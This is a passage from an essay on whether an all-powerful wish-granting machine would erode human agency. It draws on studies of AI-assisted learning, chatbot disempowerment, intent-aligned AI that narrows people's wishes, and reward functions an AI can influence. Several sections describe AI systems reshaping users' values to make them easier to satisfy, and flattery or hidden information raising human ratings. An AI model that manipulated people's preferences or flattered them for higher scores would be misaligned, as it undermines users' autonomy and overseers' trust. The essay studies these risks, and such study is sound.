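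Yudkowsky recalled an experiment on willpower in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. *Ego Depletion* (1998), by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, is the best-known study of this kind. They sat hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh baking and told some of them to eat radishes and leave the cookies alone. The students then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about eight minutes, and the others after about twenty. Baumeister concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply, which would make it hard to keep refusing bliss every day.

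Later tests mostly failed to find the effect. In 2016, Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran a standard version of the experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. The groups differed by 0.04 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked with Baumeister, led another attempt in 36 laboratories with more than 3,500 people, which was published in 2021 and found a difference of 0.06. So refusing one pleasure probably doesn't make a person noticeably less able to refuse the next.

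These experiments lasted less than an hour, and none of them offered anything like bliss. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht's *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017) is more worrying because of what it found in ordinary life, where it tracked 159 students who had set themselves goals for the semester. Students who met more temptations felt more drained and achieved less, while those who put more effort into resisting did no better. The study can't show that temptation was the cause, since struggling students may simply notice more temptations. But if it was, the corridor in Yudkowsky's game illustrates the danger fairly. A refuser would then be better off hearing less about bliss than trying harder to resist it, and the machine could help by never mentioning it unless asked.

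### Refusing with other people

Even if the machine never urges anyone to accept bliss, a person whose friends have all done so will still be under pressure to follow them. The Americans Weijers surveyed were much more willing to accept the experience machine when he said that their family and friends had already gone. Many of them may have accepted it to avoid being left alone.

Refusers also lose a kind of protection when nobody else refuses. The philosopher David Velleman described this loss in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), which discusses giving patients the option of ending their lives. A patient without the option stays alive by default and doesn't have to explain why. Once she has it, staying alive counts as her decision, and other people can expect her to justify it. She may therefore be worse off even if she chooses perfectly. Similarly, a refuser in a machine-run utopia could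 find that nobody sympathises with her toothache any more, because she could have had it switched off.

In Williams's novel, Lawrence refuses the pleasure on offer and lives alone. He cooks on a gas stove in a house kept as it was before Prime Intellect took over, on an island that visitors can reach only by passing a dangerous test. He is resigned and weary, and has been celibate for 138 years when Caroline arrives. He isn't a fair sample of people who refuse, because he is also hiding from what he has done. Still, refusal would be easier in company, because friendship, team sport and family life all need other people who are paying attention.

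The Amish show that a community can refuse for generations while the offer stays in plain view. They are surrounded by cars, televisions and mains electricity, yet roughly 85% of their children join the church as adults. Their rules often rely more on inconvenience than prohibition. Many groups keep the telephone out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed at the end of the lane, where people can make a necessary call but are unlikely to chat all evening. A village of refusers could likewise agree to make requests of the machine only at one place an hour's walk away.

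It is hard to say how far the comparison extends, because the bliss on offer is more attractive than television has ever been, and a village of sceptics might lack the religious reasons the Amish have for holding out. The high Amish retention rate could also mean that leaving is too hard, since the children finish school at about fourteen and know few outsiders. Leaving would be much easier in a machine-run utopia, where the machine would house and educate anyone who left. A village that kept its members under those conditions would presumably be offering them something they valued.

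### Whether refusers may bind their children

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's without asking what most of the children wanted. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the case and argued that adults must hold some rights in trust for children, including the right to make certain large choices once they are old enough. Parents can violate such a right years before the child could use it, by removing the option.

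Feinberg's argument mostly supports the parents who refuse bliss for their daughter. If she grows up without it, she can still ask for it at eighteen, but if she spends her childhood in it, she may never become able to want anything else. Her parents can say no when she is nine without wronging her, though they would wrong her if they hid the machine's existence or raised her to be too frightened to approach it.

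Withholding pain relief differs from withholding pleasure because it does harm straight away. A child with a broken leg doesn't benefit from her parents' principles, and she hasn't claimed a right to be unhappy. If the machine can relieve her pain safely and keep the warning that pain provides, her parents should have no power to refuse on her behalf. They may be right that a child who never suffers won't grow up to be one of them, but that is a poor reason to leave her in pain.

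### The case for leaving the offer open

Defenders of the machine can say that adding an option coerces nobody. In *Coercion* (1969), Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened otherwise. A threat makes refusing worse than that baseline, while an offer makes accepting better without making refusing worse. By this test, the form that the humanoids ask Underhill to sign isn't a genuine offer, because he will lose his business whether he signs or not, and one of them tells him, "You have no choice, really." An offer of bliss passes the test as long as refusers keep everything else, including food, company if they can find it, and relief from pain. If the machine relieved pain only for people who also accepted bliss, the offer would fail.

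Nozick's test doesn't count the refuser's empty house as coercion, because her friends left and the machine didn't threaten her. That seems right. Her friends don't have to stay unhappy for her sake, and she can't demand that the machine turn them away so that she has someone to play cards with. But she can be worse off even if no one coerced her, so the defenders' reply doesn't fully answer *Harmful Options*.

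Someone would need the right to hide the offer. One commenter on the essay asks who people should trust to remove their choices, and whether that person could be justified in doing so even without their trust. According to a reply in the thread, adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. The reply excepts parents, because they know far more than their children and usually care about them, and because humans have a long record of parenting. A superintelligent machine would have the knowledge and perhaps the care, but no such record. Designers of safeguards would still have to decide whether it may withhold the most dangerous offers.

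In most cases the machine doesn't have to decide, because a person who refuses bliss is entitled to hide the offer from herself. She can ask the machine never to mention it, which leaves the option open to her and everyone else. She will still know that it is there. If she later becomes unhappy enough to ask for it, nobody has forced her, and she may have good reasons for changing her mind.

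## Does having every wish granted reduce a person's agency?

Someone who has asked the machine never to mention bliss may still ask it for everything else. Suppose she lets it cook her dinner, plan her week and finish the shed she began in spring. She is in no danger of becoming like the woman in permanent bliss, but she may be losing agency in a different way.

The woman in bliss has no agency left, because she no longer chooses anything. The woman with the shed makes choices all day, but the worry is that they no longer matter, since her life will go well whatever she does. These two complaints need different evidence and different remedies, though people often confuse them. Experiments on lever-pressing rats can't show whether the second woman's choices matter, and a cap on bliss would not help her.

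She can have a lake in her garden by asking for one, so by the measure called empowerment she has more agency than anyone alive today. But there are also four arguments that she has less, which would support the complaint about the shed.

### When effort makes no difference

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts a person will make $999,750 without help. Its goal is for them to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives them $250 and leaves. They seem to have made 99.975% of the money themselves. But if they had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given them the whole million. Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives the person a million dollars whatever they do.

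| | The person works | The person does nothing | Difference the work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tops them up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The AI gives them a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat payment is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it interferes less with the person's life, because every dollar they earn still adds to what they have. The argument starts from the idea that people affect an outcome only if acting differently would have changed it. A helper that aims at a particular outcome adjusts its help until the outcome will be the same whatever the person does, and a very capable helper could do this for almost everything a person cares about.

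A defender of the first AI can point out that someone who stops working after it has left will end up with only $250. Yudkowsky answers that the AI left only because it knew the person wouldn't stop. He accepts the odd consequence that the flat million would be just as bad if the AI had picked that sum to bring the person to exactly $1,999,750. One reader suggests the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard.

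A machine that only grants requests does fairly well on the reader's test. It does nothing until somebody asks, and its actions then depend on the request. A machine would resemble the first AI only if it also stepped in unasked to make sure things turned out well. But a machine that only grants requests still removes the need for effort, which also worries Yudkowsky. Some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never do much, because they have no strong reason to. He doesn't want the machine to pretend to be unreliable, since people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe they do.

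He proposes that the machine set rules that are kinder than nature's but just as stable, then leave people to work within them without further interference. Stable rules help people plan, which is partly why courts follow precedent. People also know that pleading won't change how gravity affects their aeroplane. Another reader doubts that such rules could be simple. A rule against fatal accidents, for example, would need something intelligent to apply it, so people would again be dealing with a mind.

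A less drastic reply is that the woman can tell the machine to leave her shed alone. Whether the roof leaks will then depend on her. She could still let the machine take over partway through, and knowing this may spoil the job a little. But many people today build their own sheds even though they could afford a carpenter.

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky also complains about who matters in such a society. The essay discusses the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain Banks. Its human citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and have brain glands that release euphoric drugs on command. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the big ships and population centres. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first novel, Banks writes that the Culture can satisfy every desire from within itself except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people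 satisfy that urge through good works among less advanced civilisations.

Yudkowsky thinks this fails because the Minds could do the good works better and faster. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children are supposedly the heroes but Aslan, a talking lion, defeats the witch. He would rather have a superintelligence that is not a person and stays out of the way while humans slowly grow more intelligent. A commenter objects that at least one of the billions of people would want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else as the Minds do.

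The Culture's citizens have lost importance, but that doesn't mean they have lost agency. Hardly anyone alive today influences the course of civilisation, yet people still make choices that shape their own lives. A bus driver, for example, decides whom to marry and what to do on Sundays. Surgeons and others whose skills people now depend on would have the most to lose in a society like the Culture. They would have to find some other way of being needed, perhaps of the kind Bostrom describes.

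### Skills that nobody practises

Deciding things for oneself takes skills, such as following an argument or sticking with a hard problem, and these skills fade without practice. If the machine does all the work, a person may eventually be able to do little more than accept its suggestions. Researchers have begun to test the early steps of this argument on people who use AI today.

The most worrying results come from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. This group solved 57% of them and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped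 11%.

Some of that gap may have come from the way the experimenters excluded people who were bad at fractions. They corrected this in the second experiment, and the gap shrank, with chatbot users solving 71% of the final problems and people who had worked alone solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer clear. Of the chatbot users, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76%, against 89% for the others, and they skipped more problems.

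Other experiments also found harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which some of roughly 1,000 high-school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4 for mathematics practice. They did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The developers used the assistant in six ways. Groups that asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% or more, while the rest averaged below 40%, though each group was very small.

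But AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Those who had let AI write the essay kept less of the benefit. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign of harm on a test given right after AI access ended, and modest gains for less educated people.

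Evidence on skills that people already have is thinner. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, only some of whom had an AI drafting assistant. On a later task without the assistant, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better. The best-known sign of decline is from Poland, where experienced doctors began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The share of AI-free procedures in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients before and after were different, only nineteen doctors took part, and the number of growths found per procedure did not clearly fall.

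Most of these results fit the explanation that people learn less when they ask for finished answers but lose little or nothing when they ask for help understanding. A machine that grants every wish would give them whichever they asked for. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on how well they did, and 61% of those who used AI worked with it, while 9% had it do the work for them. Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved, and most of them asked for answers. The two groups differed in other ways too, but it makes sense that people with no reason to learn would take the answer, and in a machine-run utopia hardly anyone would have to learn anything.

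Even so, the skills in these studies would matter much less in a machine-run utopia. If the machine finds every growth, patients don't need doctors who can find them. People would still need to be able to decide what to ask for and to carry out their own projects. No experiment has measured the ability to decide what to ask for, and the skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments is only weak evidence of a problem with carrying out projects. The skipping followed about ten minutes with a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it lasted until the next day.

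### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic or with its researchers, draw a similar line between skills. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power over their life.

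Researchers looked for losses of agency in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during a week in December 2025. An AI model rated the conversations for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements to Claude, or let it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. Severe risk of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages and sent them unchanged. A few regretted it immediately and told Claude "it wasn't me". Other users asked whether they should shower or eat first.

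Users rated the risky conversations higher than average, but ratings were much lower where people had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. The study can't show how often harm followed, because it covers single conversations with one company's chatbot and misses people who regretted a message without saying so. It is still the most relevant evidence about a machine-run utopia, because people there would have to handle love affairs and quarrels, and Claude's users most often handed over their judgement in these matters.

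A chatbot can also leave a decision to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models for this and five other behaviours that support agency. One AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and another scored the replies. The average score for leaving important decisions to the user was 39%. Replies typically expressed hesitation but recommended something anyway. The average was 34% for encouraging people to learn and 24% for asking clarifying questions.

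Better models have since replaced these, and the scores measure what chatbots wrote rather than any effect on people's agency. But the results show a conflict between going along with users' values and leaving important decisions to them. One test used messages from users with strange priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money, to see whether the model would go along with them. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI scored 52% on this but only 18% on leaving important decisions to the user. Anthropic's models scored 25% and 60% respectively. A machine that granted every wish would be more like xAI's models, because it would respect whatever people valued and also make their decisions for them if they asked.

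### Depending on a kind master

The third argument would apply even if the machine had never weakened anyone's skills or judgement.

1. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do.
2. The machine can interfere in anyone's choices at will.
3. So everyone in a machine-run utopia is unfree, however kind the machine is.

The first premise comes from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) defends freedom as non-domination. Pettit objects to the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, because a slave with an easygoing master might then count as free. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he uses the example of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald allows his wife Nora to do almost anything she likes. Pettit thinks she is still unfree, because she can do so only as long as Torvald lets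 her.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies a similar idea to a benevolent AI that takes charge of everyone for their own good, like a legal guardian. People could then either decide for themselves and get worse results, or submit. Krook compares those who submit to the "happy slave" of propaganda from the American South, and replies that people without freedom can't be truly happy. That reply is risky because people in a machine-run utopia might really be happy. The propaganda was false, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. But slavery would have been wrong even if they had been happy, and Pettit's argument would still apply to happy people in the utopia.

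The Death Jockeys in Williams's novel show what Nora's position would be like with a machine. They nearly lost their contract with Prime Intellect because a ratio inside the machine fell below 1. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a forum essay, argues that the Minds in Banks's Culture stay in power through physical strength and monitoring, although the Culture looks gentler. In a reply to Yudkowsky, a reader called conscious bob points out that people leave and join the Culture all the time. Being able to leave helps preserve their agency, but only while the Minds allow it.

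Some philosophers reject the first premise. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who was certain never to interfere would not reduce anyone's freedom. Thomas Simpson adds that a large enough group of ordinary citizens could always band together against one person, so by Pettit's standard nobody has ever been free. Pettit thinks that laws don't dominate people who share control over them. By that reasoning, a machine bound by rules that people could contest and change would be more like a legal system than a master. But it would have to be unable to break those rules, or people would still depend on its goodwill.

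Pettit's argument is a powerful objection to an unaccountable machine, but it has little to do with whether the machine grants wishes. A hermit who never asks the machine for anything is just as much in its power as the woman with the shed. If domination is the problem, neither refusing the machine's services nor making them worse will solve it.

### Wishes that are easy to satisfy

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a machine could weaken people's agency while doing exactly what they intend. They start from the premise that intentions have causes and that the machine can become one of them. A system whose goal is to satisfy people's intentions can succeed by doing what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. People with a few simple, predictable wishes are the easiest to satisfy, so a powerful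 enough system will tend to narrow people's wishes, even if its builders made no mistakes and it does not seek power.

A person could lose agency this way without anyone planning it. Suppose the machine suggests several dinners to a woman each evening and learns from what she picks. It offers her favourites more often, she gets used to them, and after a few years she wants lasagne every night and is never disappointed. Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations in which simple learning programs recommended actions, and found that small chance biases could grow in this way. When the programs could also affect the simulated people's values, they changed them drastically, even when they had ten to a hundred times less influence than other sources. Real people are more complicated than the simulated ones, and some tire of repetition.

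This is also the only argument that a machine serving people's wishes would have a reason to guide them towards bliss. Someone whose only wish is for her bliss to continue is about as easy to satisfy as a person can be.

The argument depends on how the machine measures success. If it is rewarded for satisfying whatever people want later, it has an incentive to simplify their wants. Rewarding it only for satisfying the wishes people had before it influenced them would remove that incentive, although those wishes are hard to identify. Mitelut and colleagues propose instead that designers measure agency separately and penalise any loss of it, so that protecting agency doesn't depend on what people want.

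Sharma and colleagues tested whether a scoring model of the kind developers use to train chatbots favours disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and had the scoring model choose the best answer to each prompt. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average reply. Such scoring apparently doesn't push chatbots strongly towards making people dependent, but it doesn't discourage this either. The test looked at single replies, so it could not have detected a gradual loss of agency over years.

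### Delegation and the range of options

Delegating a task can be an exercise of agency. A composer who pays an accountant still controls her life, because she has chosen what to do with it. Riva and colleagues note that delegating part of a task can help a person do more overall, and Sharma and colleagues see nothing wrong with deference in itself. But the delegation remains the composer's own only if she can tell whether it is going well and take the work back if it isn't. Someone who can't decide between a shower and breakfast without asking has probably delegated too much.

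Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) helps explain why an easy life can still be a free one. According to Raz, an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for options with two imagined people. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Everything depends on her skill and effort, but she can't think about anything except staying alive. The Man in the Pit is safe and has enough to eat, but he can only decide things like when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz thinks neither has an autonomous life.

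The machine would rescue the Hounded Woman, and Raz doesn't think she needs hardship. But it could leave everyone like his Man in the Pit, comfortable but with only trivial choices to make. That seems unlikely as long as choices have lasting effects. The woman with the shed can have a child, leave her husband or spend thirty years learning the cello, and none of these is as trivial as choosing whether to scratch an ear. But the more consequences the machine can undo, the less such choices matter. If it could give her a cellist's hands overnight, or make her husband forget that she had left, then taking up the cello or leaving him would be a less serious choice.

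Having many options also isn't enough by itself. Raz requires independence, which people lack if a machine quietly trains them to want lasagne, however many other dishes it offers. He also requires mental abilities, so the evidence on lost skills is relevant here too, because someone who can't stick with anything has fewer real options than the machine offers.

### A life of games

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology at the University of Galway, accepts that machines threaten agency outside games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that people should welcome the end of work, but worries that they will become passive recipients of whatever machines provide. He considers having people merge with machines to keep up with them, but would prefer that people stop competing with machines and live for games and virtual worlds. He uses "virtual" to cover tennis matches as well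 as computer simulations, because tennis players agree to treat something trivial as if it mattered.

He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. This answers much of Yudkowsky's first argument. The machine can't help her win without breaking the rules, so the result still depends on how well she plays. Although the stakes wouldn't be real, her skill and her friendships with other players would be.

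Yudkowsky had already objected, in his essay on the Culture, that its games are incredibly complicated but have no enduring consequences for anybody's life. Chess suggests that he underestimates games. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and since then nobody has needed a human to find the best move. People kept playing anyway, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Serious players still study for years, often with programs that can beat them, and they treat secret help from a computer as cheating. Chess has had lasting consequences for many of them, including careers and marriages.

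Chess is the closest existing test of life after human skill stops being useful, but it is easier than the real situation would be, because its players also have jobs and families, and the best earn money and fame. Nobody knows whether games would be enough for people who had nothing else to be good at. They might be enough for someone who loves chess but not for a nurse who wants to save lives.

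Even then, people could have at least one serious job if they kept the power to change the machine's rules, as Pettit's view requires. They would have to decide what those rules should be, and the machine couldn't decide for them without becoming their master. The job would need patience and independent judgement. People who had spent a century asking for answers might be bad at it, and many would probably ask the machine how to vote.

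## Which of a person's wishes should the machine act on?

Someone who asks the machine how to vote is asking it to work out what she wants, but people often want several things at once. A recovering drinker might ask for whisky, wish he didn't want it, and ask for something else if he knew the state of his liver. Somebody has to decide which of these counts as his wish before the machine can grant it.

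The main candidates are what a person says they want now, what they would want with better information, what they want to want, and what an idealised version of them would want.

### Four candidates

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It is in box B. If the machine acts on Fred's expressed wish, he gets an empty box. A defender of expressed wishes can reply that Fred also wants the diamond, and wants it more than any particular box. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions a reply of this kind, that satisfying an ill-informed wish may do people no good overall if it frustrates weightier wishes they already have.

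There is also a practical case for taking people at their word. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should drop the matter, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too eager to interfere. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. But he doesn't extend this rule to genies. He thinks giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a deadly wish and then grant it anyway would be little better than shooting him.

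Fumagalli defends informed wishes, which are those a person can form from accurate information and careful thought about the options. Critics object that nobody can decide how much information is enough without assuming something about what is good for the person. Fumagalli answers that being informed is a matter of degree, and that the standard can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. That seems right, since someone choosing permanent bliss needs to know far more than someone choosing a sandwich. In Fred's case, the machine only has to tell him where the diamond is and ask him again.

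When a person has the facts but dislikes his own desires, it matters which of them he endorses at second order, meaning which he wants to have. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating anyone. Even leaving aside the harm to Steve, Yudkowsky doesn't think that killing him would help Fred. One objection is that people's hopes about themselves can rest on false beliefs, as Fred's seems to, because he expects to grow into a celestial being of pure energy. Yudkowsky responds by looking at what happens to the hope once Fred learns that there are no such beings. In the example, his wish to be free of hatred keeps getting stronger, so it never really depended on the myth.

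Coherent extrapolated volition combines all these corrections and takes them further. Yudkowsky defines it as what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they hope to be, and had grown up together for longer. He proposed it as the first goal for a superintelligence acting for all of humanity, but a forum essay co-written by crazy88 considers what it would mean for one person. In a comment there, Yudkowsky suggests that a machine might start by building a model of how someone makes decisions, replacing the person's beliefs in the model with its own knowledge, and running the model again. If a man reached for a glass of bleach, thinking it was water, the updated model of him would choose water instead.

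But a sufficiently improved Fred may have little in common with the present one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If enough education would turn the hunter into the scientist, a machine that acted on the scientist's wishes might do nothing the hunter cares about.

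Yudkowsky's reply relies on what he calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The greater the distance, the less the machine should trust the wish, especially if the wish is for something specific and not just a warning. Suppose people's far wiser future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them from destroying it. By the same rule, an idealised self could have the machine withhold bliss from someone, but could hardly have it impose bliss on anyone. This is a sensible precaution for most people, but it wrongly treats withholding bliss as safe even for someone in constant misery.

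### When the choice changes the chooser

These corrections work best when a person would recognise the corrected wish as her own. Suppose instead that bliss would change what a woman called Ruth cares about. Before the change, she rates an ordinary year at 6 out of 10 and a year of bliss at 2. Afterwards, she rates an ordinary year at 1 and a year of bliss at 10. She has all the facts the machine can give her, and she approves of her own wishes both before and after the change.

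| Rule for the machine | If Ruth is living an ordinary life | If Ruth is already in bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Follow her present wishes | Keeps her out (6 against 2) | Keeps her in (10 against 1) |
| Follow her later wishes | Puts her in (10 against 6) | Keeps her in |
| Follow her original wishes | Keeps her out (6 against 2) | Takes her out, although she protests |
| Add up her ratings year by year | Puts her in if it plans at least three years ahead | Keeps her in |
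| Act only where both selves agree | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Following Ruth's present wishes makes the machine's choice depend on the state she is already in, although it sounds respectful. If someone tricked her into bliss and the bliss changed her so that she wanted to stay, the machine would have to keep her there.

If the machine follows her later wishes, it chooses the life she would rate higher once she was living it. She would give an ordinary life 6 and a life of bliss 10, so the machine wireheads her whatever she says beforehand. It would do the same to anyone whose ratings would shift as hers do, so it could wirehead everyone against their will and nobody would mind afterwards.

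Acting on Ruth's original wishes would protect her from this, but if she is already in bliss, the machine would have to drag her out while she begs to stay. If her new ratings lasted, she would then spend decades in a life she rates at 1. If the machine also restored her old ratings, she would probably thank it, but she would have been just as grateful to be left where she was.

The machine could try to compromise by adding up Ruth's ratings, counting each year as she rates it at the time, but it would then overrule her if it planned far enough ahead. Suppose her old self rates the first year of bliss and her new self rates the rest. Over one year, ordinary life totals 6 and bliss totals 2. Over two years both total 12, and over three years bliss leads by 22 to 18.

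A machine that acts only when both selves agree avoids all of these results, but only because it never acts, since one self objects to any move into or out of wireheading.

Some of these rules also assume that a 10 from the later Ruth means more than a 6 from the earlier one. The essay co-written by crazy88 points out that comparing one person's ratings at different times is much like comparing two people's ratings, and there may be no common scale. Following her later wishes and adding up her ratings both depend on such comparisons.

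Idealising Ruth doesn't help much either. The philosopher David Sobel objects that a person has many idealised selves, one for each moment of her life, and that they may give conflicting advice. The essay proposes a parliament, in which the machine would simulate versions of Ruth extrapolated from different starting times and let them vote and bargain. This would produce a decision, but the result could depend on how many seats went to versions of her who had already been in bliss. The essay concedes that somebody would have to select the members carefully, since most members of a randomly selected parliament might be insane.

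### A formal model of changing wishes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) state this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers often describe a decision-maker's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The aim is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

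The standard model has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, written R<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's state of mind. The same event may score 2 under one θ and 10 under another, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's situation is ambiguous in this sense.

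Their own example is about Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. They compare eight notions of alignment, meaning eight answers to the question of which reward function should score each step. Five of them closely match the rules in the table, and each has a flaw:

- Scoring each step by the person's present θ, without looking ahead, still allows manipulation that pays off immediately, such as clickbait.
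- Scoring everything by the final θ gives the AI a free hand to change people. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, because people rate an answer after reading it, so flattery or hiding information can raise the score.
- Scoring everything by the original θ can lock people in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest, the AI will try to win him back.
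- Adding up the scores as θ changes, as many recommendation systems do with clicks, rewards the AI for making people easier to please.
- Acting only when every possible θ rates the result at least as highly as inaction is safe but often leaves the AI with nothing to do, as in Bob's case.

They also prove a theorem about the running total. Suppose a person has only two possible reward functions, and the AI can cause a permanent change from one to the other. If the long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Ruth's average would be 10 instead of 6, so the theorem applies to her.

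A person's original wishes can fail to protect them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An AI that acted only on his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

Three other notions are meant to avoid these problems. One uses the wishes a person would have developed if the AI had done nothing, but then the AI can't help anyone develop better ones. Another forbids any policy that alters how a person's wishes develop, which in most of the examples leaves only inaction. The last picks one reward function as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this group, and object that someone has to choose the function and that Derek's problem can still arise. They conclude that all eight notions either risk harmful influence or are too cautious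 to be much use.

These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would. Three of the notions also depend on a clear definition of the AI doing nothing, which is hard to give in a machine-run utopia, where everybody might go without food if the machine did nothing.

More important, we can't tell good changes from bad ones by the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same structure can make the influence look desirable. Suppose an alcoholic rates a year of drinking at 6 and a sober year at 2, and after treatment he rates them at 1 and 10. His numbers are the same as Ruth's, but many people would trust his later self. They presumably think that drinking had impaired his earlier judgement, or that sobriety lets him care about other things again. These are views about what is good for people and which influences are legitimate,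 and we can't derive them from any formula for combining ratings.

### Choices nobody can judge in advance

Ruth's rating of 2 was also a guess, because she had never been in bliss. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues on Oxford University Press's blog that some choices always involve this kind of guess. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they say they love it but can't explain why to a human. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person has to go through it to know what it is like and it also changes her core preferences. The person in the example can judge a vampire's life from the inside only after she has become one and has a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks the decision to have a first child is much the same. According to *Who are you?* (2023), she concludes that nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically.

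The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies from critics who think people can know more than Paul allows. Someone who has tasted green and red grapes can make a reasonable guess about how a yellow one tastes, and someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Paul answers that parenthood would then not be transformative for that person. Statistics might also help. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman with no reason to think she is unusual may be able to conclude that she has an even chance of finding it so.

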